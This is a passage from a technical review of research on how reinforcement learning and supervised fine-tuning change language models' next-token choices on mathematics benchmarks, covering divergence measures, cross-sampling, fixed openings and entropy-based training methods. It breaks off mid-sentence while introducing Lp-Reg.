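To test whether sparse change is a feature of all fine-tuning or only of reinforcement learning, Meng and colleagues made the same measurement on a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training data were 42,000 responses from a collection distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. SFT produced many more highly divergent positions than reinforcement learning with DAPO did. Divergence was higher throughout the response, though again greatest near the start, and the SFT model more often favoured tokens to which the base model had given low probability.

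SFT also made the model much more certain than the base model, as Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about imitation predicts. But its changes fell at high-entropy positions even more consistently than DAPO's. The team notes that this may be partly because text in the SFT model's style is unfamiliar to the base model. Even so, the result suggests that reinforcement learning is not the only training method whose changes concentrate at high-entropy positions.

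In runs with the same amount of data and the same number of steps, SFT also moved the weights farther than reinforcement learning did, by a factor of 2.4 in the 32B model and 6.9 in the 7B model.

These experiments compare reinforcement learning on a model's own responses with imitation of another model's responses. They don't show whether the training method or the source of the responses matters. A model that imitated only its own correct responses would have far less new wording to learn, and might differ from its base at far fewer positions.

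### Counting changed first choices

A simpler method is to count the positions where the two models' top tokens differ, ignoring probabilities. Akgül and colleagues did this in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, using publicly available models. The base model answered MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers recorded the trained model's top token. They called the position "reranked" if that token was in the base model's top five but not first, and "shifted" if it was outside the top five.

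| Base model and training | Reranked (%) | Shifted (%) | Entropy at reranked positions, relative to unchanged ones | Average base-model rank of the new favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09 | 0.02 | 7.6 times | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03 | 0.01 | 8.3 times | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96 | 0.12 | 9.4 times | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29 | 0.02 | 12.6 times | 2.25 |

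A shifted position is one where the trained model's top-ranked token was outside the base model's top five. Akgül and colleagues write that they observed none in any pair of models, but their table lists a very small number, between 0.01% and 0.12% of positions. That is between about one token in 10,000 and one in 830. Shifted positions make up between 1% and 3% of all positions where the top-ranked token changed.

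The entropy ratios are weaker evidence about where training acts than they first appear, because a small nudge can change the first choice where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Moving a 51:49 choice to 49:51 is enough, although the JS divergence is only 0.0002. At a 99:1 position, the same nudge would leave the first choice unchanged, so this method would not detect it. The reranked positions would therefore have high entropy even if training had nudged every position equally. For GRPO, however, the results based on KL and JS divergence agree with the entropy ratios.

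### Why the percentages differ

Akgül and colleagues found changes at 1% to 4% of positions, while the first study found more than negligible divergence at up to 17% for DAPO and up to 2% for SimpleRL. These figures measure different things, and several choices of method affect them:

- Meng and colleagues scored text by the trained model, and Akgül and colleagues scored text by the base model. A trained model may write things that the base model rarely would, such as a doubt about a finished calculation, and the two may disagree more about what comes next.
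- A JS divergence can register a change in confidence that leaves the first choice alone. Counting first choices can register a near-tie that tipped over, where the divergence is almost zero. Neither set of positions contains the other.
- Akgül and colleagues' base model always took its most likely token, so its responses never reached the contexts that follow a less likely choice. The other study drew tokens at random, within the top-p limit.

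The problems also differed, and MATH-500 is much easier than the AIME. Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated responses to AIME problems by random sampling but compared the first-choice tokens of the trained and base models. For Qwen3-4B, these differed at about 4.0% of all tokens. Akgül and colleagues found 2.3% for a different trained version of the same base model.

The number of changed positions may depend more on how much the model learned than on any of the factors above. Akgül and colleagues used the same method to measure two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, and the PPO model had about four times as many changed first choices as the GRPO model. The PPO model had also improved more on MATH-500, from 58.6% to 73.2%, while the GRPO model reached 65.6%. Between DAPO and SimpleRL, the model that improved more also had more changed first choices. Two pairs don't establish a rule, especially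 since the recipes and training data also differed, but they are a reason not to treat any one percentage as typical of reinforcement learning.

The responses in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, so even a small percentage of disagreements came to around 250 per response. Among the most common were replacing "the" with the opening of a formula, a full stop and blank line with a full stop alone, and "Perhaps" with "Maybe". The trained model replaced "Perhaps" with "Maybe" 1,309 times in all, more often than it replaced "So" with "Wait" (872 times). Most disagreements involved rarer substitutions than these, and the 100 most common substitutions made up only 17% of the total.

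A list of words also cannot identify the changed positions. In Meng and colleagues' data, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at highly divergent positions, but most occurrences of "the" had low divergence.

### The direction of the change

The JS divergence gives a position one number, whichever token appears there. It doesn't say which tokens gained and which lost. The same Alibaba team took this up in a companion paper. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used the signed difference in log probability for the token that actually appears in the text:

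Δ log p = log p(trained model) − log p(base model)

When the probabilities of "so" and "thus" swap from 60:40 to 40:60, Δ log p is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 if the text has "so" and +0.405 if it has "thus".

The team computed Δ log p, the trained model's log probability for a token minus the base model's, for three pairs of models on AIME 2024 problems. Most tokens had values near zero, which again indicates sparse change. Text by the trained models had a tail of large positive values, and text by the base models had a tail of large negative ones. Entropy and KL divergence had almost the same distribution in both kinds of text. The team takes this as evidence that the direction of the change reveals something entropy and KL divergence miss. However, the definition of Δ log p guarantees part of the contrast. If the trained model samples from its unmodified distribution, the average of Δ log p over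 its tokens equals a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the base model generates the text this way, the average is minus a KL divergence.

The tokens with the largest increases tended to have low probabilities in both models. This is compatible with the earlier result that training rarely promotes unlikely tokens, because the two measures give weight to different changes. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 has a Δ log p of 2.3, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a Δ log p of only 0.59. Yet the first change barely affects what the model writes at that position, with a JS divergence of about 0.002 in a two-token choice, while the second affects it a great deal.

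The choice of measure also affects how well entropy predicts the changes. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues marked the 10% of tokens with the lowest Δ log p, instead of the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence, the success rate of their best single predictor dropped from about 95% to 63% on a separate set of mathematics problems. They consider this signed label noisy because most tokens in that set had a positive difference, so the lowest tenth included many small differences. In the companion paper's token-swapping experiments, selecting positions by divergence worked better than selecting them by entropy, and the team concludes that the changes may not be restricted to high-entropy positions.

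The team also pushed the model further in the direction training had taken it. At selected positions, they added a tenth of Δ log p to each token's log probability, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. In a choice between two tokens, one that training had raised from 0.3 to 0.6 would rise to about 0.63. Doing this at 5.2% of positions raised the DAPO model's AIME 2024 score from 52.50% to 55.31%, and doing it at 20% gave 55.10%. The gain could be due to chance, because with 32 responses to each of 30 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 2.3 points from random sampling. The similar scores at 5.2% and 20% still fit the other evidence that most positions contribute little.

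## Do the few changed positions account for the gain?

Two models can differ slightly at thousands of positions, and those differences might add up. They can also differ sharply at a position where the choice doesn't matter, such as between "Perhaps" and "Maybe". To find out which differences raise the score, Meng and colleagues used a method they call cross-sampling, in which the base model and the trained model write a response together. One model supplies most of the tokens, and the other supplies those at selected positions.

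### Two models writing one response

One model is the primary model and the other is the intervening model. Each token is produced in four steps:

1. Both models read the same text so far and compute their next-token distributions.
2. The program calculates the JS divergence between the two distributions.
3. If the divergence is above a threshold ε, the next token comes from the intervening model. Otherwise it comes from the primary model.
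4. The token joins the text, and both models read the result before the next step.

In the forward direction, the base model writes the text except for some tokens that come from the trained model. In the reverse direction, the two models swap roles.

The team also limited the number of interventions to *k*, after which the primary model finishes the response alone. A limit of 20 therefore covers the first 20 positions where the models diverge, which may not be the 20 most important.

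Some interventions change nothing because both models draw the same token. With SimpleRL in the forward direction on AIME 2024, the trained model made about 75 interventions per response, but only 38 of them changed the token. With DAPO it made 410, of which 280 changed the token. The table counts only the interventions that changed a token, at the budget where accuracy roughly reached the other model's level. All the models derive from Qwen2.5-32B.

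| Test | Training | Direction | Swaps per response | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy of primary model alone (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | forward | 38 | 3.9 | 8.2 | above 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reverse | 29 | 5.0 | 25.5 | below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | forward | 280 | 7.8 | 8.2 | above 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reverse | 173 | 10.1 | 44.8 | below 8.5 |
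| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | forward | 13 | 1.5 | 5.3 | above 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reverse | 31 | 4.7 | 12.7 | below 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | forward | 230 | 6.5 | about 5 | above 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reverse | 181 | 9.9 | 32 | below 4.5 |

The base model can write more than 92% of the tokens in a response and still score as well as the trained model, if the trained model writes the rest. Replacing a tenth or less of the trained model's tokens with the base model's is enough to remove its whole advantage.

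On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL scored above 14%, while the trained model alone scored 12.7%. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures. But each score comes from 960 responses, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points from random sampling, and chance alone could explain it.

### How many decisions is that?

With DAPO, the trained model replaced 280 tokens per response on AIME 2024, or about one in every 13. That is "a small fraction of tokens", but it is more than "a few decisions". SimpleRL needed far fewer replacements, but it also had less than half as much improvement to recover.

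The smallest sufficient number could be lower, because the procedure takes divergent positions in order rather than picking the best ones. Accuracy rose steadily as the budget grew and fell about as steadily in the reverse direction. Meng and colleagues infer that the gain is spread over many positions, but an average over 960 responses would also look smooth if each response depended on a single swap that came early in some responses and late in others.

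Many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a reader. Perhaps wording that means the same to us leads the model to different continuations, as with the opening parenthesis that changed GPT-3.5's answer in the forking-paths experiments. Or perhaps most of the swaps make little difference and a minority account for the gain. Cross-sampling measures the swaps together, so it can't show which explanation is right. Testing that would require resampling before and after each swap.

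Even at highly divergent positions, the trained model's token was usually among the base model's top three. But a long run of individually plausible choices can be very unlikely as a whole, so training can select tokens the base model ranks highly without selecting solutions it often writes. If the base model had an even chance of making the trained model's choice at each of 38 positions, it would make all 38 about once in 275 billion attempts. This is not the base model's chance of success, because other combinations may work just as well.

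### Which results follow by construction?

If the threshold is zero and the budget is unlimited, the trained model supplies the token wherever the two distributions differ. Where they are identical, the choice of model doesn't matter. The mixture is therefore equivalent to the trained model, however many positions training changed, so full recovery under these conditions can't show whether a few positions account for the gain.

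The "oracle" test in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* has this problem. Akgül and colleagues repeated their count of changed top tokens, but this time they put the trained model's top token into the base model's response wherever the two models' top tokens differed. The resulting accuracy exactly equalled the trained model's for all four pairs of models, and they concluded that these token choices cause the whole gain.

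The accuracy was guaranteed to match the trained model's. At each position, the test either keeps a token that both models rank first or inserts the trained model's first choice, so the finished response is word for word what the trained model would have written. The accuracy would have matched even if training had changed every token. Only the share of tokens replaced is informative, and it repeats the earlier count.

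Cross-sampling with a threshold above zero is a real test, because it leaves the smaller differences in place. Meng and colleagues prove a limit on how much those can matter. If the switching rule uses KL divergence, with the same threshold ε, then

D(mixture ‖ intervening model) ≤ ε × E[N₀]

where D is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, and E[N₀] is the average number of positions left to the primary model. With ε at 0.03 and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 30 nats. That is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the accuracies must lie within 10 points of each other only if D is at most 0.02 nats. So theory allowed the small differences to add up to a large loss of accuracy, and the experiment shows that they didn't.

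The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen2.5-32B models, but the forward threshold for Mistral-Small-24B with SimpleRL was 0.002. This is low enough to swap tokens where the models barely differ, so the Mistral result is weaker evidence that only large differences account for the gain.

The mixed responses in which Zhang, Lu and colleagues counted changed first choices provide another test. The trained model supplied only the 4% of tokens where the two models' top choices differed. The base model used its own probabilities everywhere else, so the mixture left out any changes from training that didn't alter the first choice, and a large gain was not guaranteed. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems still rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, about 90% of the gain achieved by the trained model, which scored 19.32%. On MATH-500 the mixture recovered the whole gain. The mixed responses were also nearly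 twice as long as the base model's average of 3,248 tokens, and close to the trained model's 6,504, even though the base model wrote almost all of the tokens.

### Random swaps and uncertain positions

To test whether the DAPO-trained model's tokens help wherever they are inserted, Meng and colleagues swapped them in at random positions, and accuracy rose only slowly. This control is weak because the two models barely differ at most positions, so most random swaps replace a token with one drawn from almost the same distribution.

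As a different control, Akgül and colleagues inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 at the positions where the two models' top choices differed. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so just changing the token at these positions isn't enough to improve accuracy. But a random choice from 20 will often be a poor token, while the trained model's choice ranked second on average in the base model's ranking. Always inserting the base model's second choice would have been a harder test.

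The entropy-gated version is more informative than the oracle because it isn't guaranteed to match the trained model. It inserts the trained model's top token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2 nats, without checking for disagreement, which covered 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It keeps the base model's tokens at more confident positions, even where the two models disagree. Accuracy equalled the trained model's for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and came close for the same base model with PPO. For the other two pairs, it improved substantially on the base model but fell short of the trained one. Disagreements at uncertain positions therefore account for the whole gain in one pair and for much of it in the others. The base model's entropy is enough to choose where to intervene, but the replacement tokens still have to come from the trained model.

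### A larger model's tokens also help

These experiments are often taken to show that reinforcement learning selects abilities the base model already had. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) favour that view, but their experiment in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* gives a reason for caution. They let Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, take over from the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, for one token at a time where the disagreement between the two spiked. Qwen3-8B is a separate model with about 13 times as many parameters, not a trained version of Qwen3-0.6B.

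| How Qwen3-0.6B wrote its responses | Tokens from the 8B model (%) | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| alone | 0 | 13.0 |
| 8B model at random positions | 25 | 26.4 |
| 8B model at the start only | 25 | 25.7 |
| 8B model at disagreements | about 4 | 29.1 |
| 8B model at disagreements | about 13 | 52.4 |

The choice of positions mattered, since changing 4% of the tokens, at well-chosen positions, produced a larger gain than changing 25% at random positions. About a third of the tokens the 8B model supplied were planning words, which make up only 1.9% of the base model's text.

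But with 13% of its tokens from the 8B model, the small model also beat its own reasoning version, which scored 43.4%. That result is hard to attribute entirely to abilities the small model already had. The 8B model reads the problem at every step, and when it inserts "but" after a mistake, the word signals that something is wrong. Cross-sampling therefore can't distinguish between helping a model use abilities it already has and giving it new information. The same doubt applies when the inserted tokens come from the base model's own trained version.

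Shen and colleagues also report that the two models tend to disagree where the base model is uncertain. Their measure of disagreement, cross-entropy, partly guarantees this result. It equals the base model's entropy plus a KL divergence, so a position where the base model is uncertain scores high even if the two models agree perfectly.

### Training only at uncertain positions

If the base model's entropy identifies the positions that matter, it should be possible to train there without a trained model to copy. Akgül and colleagues built a method called ReasonMaxxer to test this:

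1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 150 mathematics problems, and an automatic check marks them.
2. The program keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong responses, which gives 1,000 responses to train on.
3. Each response gets an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
4. The program marks the positions where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, typically a few per cent of tokens.
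5. Training raises the probability of the tokens at those positions in right responses and lowers it in wrong ones. Everywhere else, a KL penalty holds the model close to the base model.

Written as a loss to minimise, with the sums covering the marked and unmarked positions respectively and each averaged over its positions, this is

L = −Σ A log p(token) + 0.2 Σ D(base ‖ trained)

Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, while the base model's weights stay frozen. It goes through the 1,000 responses once. For each base model, the table compares the results with the best-scoring publicly available reinforcement learning model that the researchers tested. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

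| Base model | Base (%) | Best RL model (%) | Training cost | ReasonMaxxer (%) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | $200 | 28.2 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | $6,300 | 47.2 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | $600 | 46.3 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | $103,000 | 44.0 | $25 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 5.5 | $600 | 8.9 | $8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9 | 35.6 | $2,268 | 40.1 | $4 |
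| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 20.0 | $100 | 27.8 | $4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | $4,600 | 47.6 | $4 |

The researchers measured ReasonMaxxer's costs directly, but several of the others are estimates. They derived the $103,000 figure from a published training recipe because the developers of that model had not reported how long training took. Even if the estimates are several times too high, the difference is still very large.

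"Matches full RL" needs qualifying, though. On the 2024 AIME, ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 1.7% to 11.7%, ahead of SimpleRL at 6.7%. Both the base model and SimpleRL scored far higher on the same problems in Meng and colleagues' tests, so the settings evidently differ a good deal. ReasonMaxxer's table also leaves out DAPO, which did best in those tests. The Qwen3-4B comparison looks odd too. The reinforcement learning model beat its base by 23 points on MATH-500 but scored only 5.0% on the AMC, another school competition, where the base scored 21.6%. The test format may explain the low AMC score. Without the AMC and AIME, the reinforcement learning model averages 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer 57.2%, which reverses their order.

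It is also debatable whether ReasonMaxxer avoids reinforcement learning. An automatic check supplies the reward, and the update at each marked position is a policy gradient with GRPO's advantage. ReasonMaxxer drops the loop in which the improving model keeps writing new responses. Training on wrong responses also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 39.8% when it was trained only on right responses, and to 50.2% with the full method.

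The scores also don't show that training at uncertain positions works better than training at others. The researchers varied the entropy threshold and found that a wide range of values worked, but the natural control would be to train at the same number of random positions. In the masking experiments described earlier, a random fifth of tokens did nearly as well as the most uncertain fifth. Meng and colleagues got a similarly ambiguous result when they changed the weight of each token's advantage in DAPO. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they gave more weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most, and to 44.9% when they gave more weight to those changing least.

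ReasonMaxxer's small dataset is better evidence about what the base model could already do. Fifty problems, with solutions the model wrote itself, can hardly teach it much mathematics. If training on them produces most of the gain of a modest reinforcement learning run, the base model probably had most of the necessary knowledge but used it unreliably.

### A fixed two-token opening

The cleanest evidence for selection comes from an intervention that uses neither a model trained by reinforcement learning nor any knowledge of the problem. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42.2% to 77.9%, slightly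 above the 75.0% of the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.6%, about the same as after reinforcement learning.

To find these openings, the researchers listed the 20 that each base model was most likely to write. They tried each opening on 30 practice problems, with 16 responses per problem. They then chose the opening whose responses agreed most often on the final answer, which requires no answer key.

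Not every fixed opening helps. With ten random openings, Olmo scored between 27% and 47%, compared with 41.5% with no fixed opening in the same test. All ten made the responses longer, so extra length alone can't explain the gain. Without a fixed opening, the base model began 29% of its responses with the good opening, a blank line, and 72% of those were correct. It began 56% with a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct.

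In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the good opening from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. To test how much of the gain comes from the opening, the researchers swapped openings between the Olmo base model and its trained version. Each opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
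|---|---|---|
| base model | base model | 41.7 |
| base model | trained model | 43.7 |
| trained model | trained model | 75.1 |
| trained model | base model | 77.7 |

Here the opening accounts for essentially the whole gain. Unlike the oracle test, this result could easily have been different, because the base model wrote thousands of tokens without help. The opening works equally well when it is the same for every problem, so it can't contain any part of a solution, and the base model must already have been able to solve these problems. With 16 attempts per problem and no fixed opening, it solved 94% of them at least once.

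The opening explains less of the gain on harder problems, at least for Olmo:

| Benchmark | Base (%) | Base with fixed opening (%) | Trained model (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 70 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49 |

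Half of the improvement on the 2024 AIME must come from something other than these two tokens. For Qwen3-14B, the opening recovered the whole gain even on that test, but the comparison was with a run of only 300 training steps on easier problems. An opening also can't explain the DAPO results from cross-sampling, where accuracy kept rising over hundreds of swaps.

The effect also depends on the model, the prompt and where the text is inserted. The researchers found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, and the best ones added only 2 to 3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out full solutions. An Olmo-3-32B model trained by reinforcement learning scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training but 54.3% with another prompt. Fixing the opening under that second prompt raised the score to 92.4%, so training had apparently taught the model to start well with one particular prompt.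 Inserting "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph raised accuracy to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

"Okay" probably works because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of the training Olmo went through before reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. Responses that began with a blank line and "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time with the normal data and 37.2% of the time with the edited data, almost as often as those that began with "Okay".

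## Why would training act where the model is uncertain?

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the pattern described so far follows from this formula. It makes the training signal larger on average at uncertain positions, where a given change in the logits also changes the probabilities more. Information theory also limits how strongly a confident choice can be related to the reward.

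### The size of the push

A token *v* with logit z_v has the probability

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the model wrote token *o* in a rollout with advantage A. Its log probability is z_o − log Σ exp(z_k). Differentiating with respect to each logit, and leaving clipping aside, gives the direction in which training pushes the logits:

- for the token the model wrote, A × (1 − p_o)
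- for every other token, −A × p_v

With an advantage of 1, a 50:50 choice between two words gives the written word a push of +0.5 and the other −0.5. At a 99:1 position, the pushes are only +0.01 and −0.01 if the model wrote the likely word, but +0.99 and −0.99 if it wrote the unlikely one, almost twice as large as at the 50:50 position.

A fair comparison therefore needs an average over the words the model might write. Squaring the pushes and adding them up gives 1 − 2p_o + Σp², and the average of p_o over the model's own draws is Σp². The expected squared gradient, for an advantage of 1, is therefore

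1 − 2Σp² + Σp² = 1 − Σp²

This is 0.5 for the 50:50 choice and 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001 = 0.0198 for the 99:1 choice, about 25 times less. In the 99:1 case, 99% of the total comes from the one draw in a hundred that produces the unlikely word. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) get the same expression in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* by averaging the push on the written token.

A large squared gradient doesn't guarantee a large net change, since pushes from right and wrong rollouts can cancel. For a choice between two words, the average push on the first word's logit is

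p₁ × p₂ × (A₁ − A₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the average advantages of rollouts that continue with each word. For the same gap in advantage, this too is about 25 times larger at 50:50 (0.25 times the gap) than at 99:1 (0.0099 times the gap). Uncertainty thus multiplies whatever difference the words make to the reward. For "so" and "thus" the difference is probably close to zero, and so is the product.

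Training adjusts weights, though, and the same weights produce the logits at every position. Lv and colleagues checked whether the relationship also holds for gradients on the weights. Partway through a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they computed the gradient of each token's log probability with respect to the weights in two responses. On logarithmic axes, the gradient's size rose roughly in a straight line with token entropy. They also proved that the gradient on the logits and the entropy shrink together as the written token's probability approaches 1. The proof doesn't cover unlikely tokens written where the model is confident, which have low entropy and a large gradient.

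### The same change shows more at uncertain positions

Adding 1 to a token's logit always multiplies its odds by 2.718, but the change in its probability depends heavily on the starting probability. The table shows this change for a choice between two words, along with the JS divergence used in the earlier measurements.

| Probability before | Probability after adding 1 to the logit | JS divergence |
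|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 0.029 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 0.007 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.002 |

To overturn a 55:45 preference between two tokens, training has to close a gap of 0.2 between their logits. For a 99:1 preference, the gap is 4.6.

A broad change inside the model can look sparse in its output, because equal small changes to the logits at every position show up mainly where the model is uncertain. This affects comparisons of whole distributions as well as the counts of changed first choices discussed earlier. Even random changes to the logits would produce the same pattern. The finding that changed positions are mostly uncertain ones is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning acts specifically on those positions. The same effect may help explain why the changes from supervised fine-tuning also fell at high-entropy positions, although that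 method supplies a target token at every position.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. SimpleRL left more than 98% of next-token distributions almost unchanged, so even among the most uncertain fifth of positions, at least nine in ten hardly changed. Another factor must determine which uncertain positions change, and the obvious candidate is the gap in advantage between the alternative tokens.

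The two effects of the softmax also multiply. A small change in the gap between two logits changes the probabilities by p₁p₂ times as much, and the average push on that gap is also proportional to p₁p₂, so the change in the probabilities scales with (p₁p₂)². For the same difference in advantage, one small update therefore changes the probabilities about 640 times as much at a 50:50 position as at a 99:1 position. This calculation ignores the spillover between positions described earlier, so the true ratio may be much smaller.

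*CreditFilter* provides some evidence from actual training. It trained a model for five more steps from each of three checkpoints of one run, either giving extra weight to uncertain tokens or weighting all tokens equally. The extra weight moved the model's parameters no further, but it moved the output distributions 1.4 to 2.3 times as far, measured by KL divergence. From a checkpoint of an ordinary DAPO run, however, the output distributions moved only 0.86 times as far, so the effect evidently depends on the state of the model.

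### How much a token can reveal about the reward

Suppose someone has read a response up to a certain position and is told whether the finished response was correct. This helps them guess the next word if that word decided the outcome, but probably doesn't help if the candidates were "so" and "thus". Mutual information, written I, measures how much it helps on average. It is the average KL divergence between the next-token distribution among rollouts with a given reward and the original distribution.

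By Bayes' rule,

p(token | reward) / p(token) = p(reward | token) / p(reward)

so a token becomes more likely in hindsight exactly when it made the observed outcome more likely. He and colleagues treat this ratio as the ideal basis for assigning credit to tokens. Computing it would require many continuations from every position, but there is a simple limit on its average effect:

I(token; reward) = H(token) − H(token | reward) ≤ H(token)

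The term H(token | reward) is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the reward is known. It can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the token entropy.

| Choice | Effect on the outcome | Token entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | one word always succeeds, the other always fails | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 50 : 50 | none | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99 : 1 | the likely word always succeeds, the unlikely one always fails | 0.056 | 0.056 |

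The first two rows have the same entropy, although the choice determines the outcome in one and has no effect on it in the other. The last row shows that the bound applies to an average. Choosing the unlikely word there makes the rollout fail, but this happens in only one rollout in a hundred, so we learn little about most rollouts from that position.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't exceed the entropy of the reward either. A reward that is simply right or wrong has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. That is close to 0.672 nats, the cutoff for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in the original survey. Above that cutoff, more token entropy barely raises the limit, which is the same at 2 nats as at 0.7. The bound is a good reason to expect little from near-certain positions, but it gives no reason to prefer the most uncertain positions within the top fifth.

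### Uncertainty multiplied by consequence

A token's importance also depends on how much the outcome differs between the alternatives. *CreditFilter* separates these two ingredients. It defines the forking value of a position as the variance of the probability of success across the possible next tokens, and proves that

forking value = C × κ

Here C is 1 − Σp², which equals the expected squared gradient and is also the probability that two independent draws give different tokens. The consequence, κ, is half the average squared difference in the probability of success between two draws that differ. A 50:50 choice between certain success and certain failure has a forking value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The forking value is zero for two interchangeable words and 0.0198 × 0.5, or about 0.01, for the fatal 1% word.

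The expected forking values of the tokens in a response add up to the variance of the reward, V(1 − V), where V is the probability that the model solves the problem. If the model solves a problem half the time, the expected total is 0.25, whether its responses have a hundred tokens or ten thousand. A single 50:50 choice that decided the outcome would account for the whole total. A typical token in a long response must therefore have a tiny forking value, even though GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage.

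The researchers estimated forking values for Qwen3-8B's base model by trying several next tokens at sampled positions and completing each branch. In correct responses, the 10% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong responses, the top 20% accounted for 63%. This is direct evidence that uncertain positions tend to affect the outcome more, but about a third of the forking value lay in the 80% of positions that an entropy mask discards.

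The consequence of a choice varied much less than its uncertainty. It was fairly flat over most of the top fifth of tokens by entropy, but about six times higher in the top 0.25%, roughly two tokens per response. Below the top fifth, the estimates were too noisy to show a trend. These results come from one model and mathematical problems, but they suggest that entropy works as a guide mainly because the chance of a different token falls steeply as entropy decreases.

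Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. Suppose the model would continue with the next step of a calculation 98% of the time and with "wait" 2% of the time. The position's entropy is 0.098 nats, far below the cutoff for the top fifth of positions. When the model does write "wait", that token's gradient is nearly twice as long as at a 50:50 position. Such updates can overturn confident predictions, as sometimes happens with DAPO, but an entropy mask would normally block them.

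### Training on one group of tokens

He and colleagues tested the argument by dividing tokens into four sets, according to whether the response was right or wrong and whether the token's entropy was above or below the average for its group of rollouts. About a quarter of tokens had above-average entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set at a time, with two runs for each.

Training on the low-entropy tokens of correct responses helped at first, but it took 5.5 times as many steps as training on their high-entropy tokens to reach the same AIME accuracy, and the model's entropy collapsed. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the resulting model solved fewer problems than the base model. For incorrect responses, training on high-entropy tokens improved accuracy about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy tokens and reached a higher final accuracy.

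So the low-entropy tokens did carry some signal, which fits their smaller gradients and the lower cap on the information they can provide. We can't determine from this experiment which of the two explanations matters more, since both predict slower learning from confident positions.

The group's method, HAPO, trains on every token but adjusts each token's advantage according to its entropy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HAPO scored 48.6% on average, compared with 47.9% for training on the top 20% and 47.2% for DAPO. With a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning, HAPO scored 57.0%, training on the top 20% scored 53.7%, and DAPO scored 55.1%. The published settings let HAPO raise or lower an advantage by at most 10%. A gain of one or two points over DAPO is surprising for such a small adjustment, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it.

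### Choosing tokens by their probability

The example of "wait" suggests looking at the probability of the written token as well as the entropy of the position. Huang and colleagues do this in a method called Lp-Reg, which protects certain unlikely tokens in wrong responses. In a wrong response, the negative advantage pushes down every token, including an occasional "perhaps" that might be useful elsewhere. Lp-Reg works as follows:

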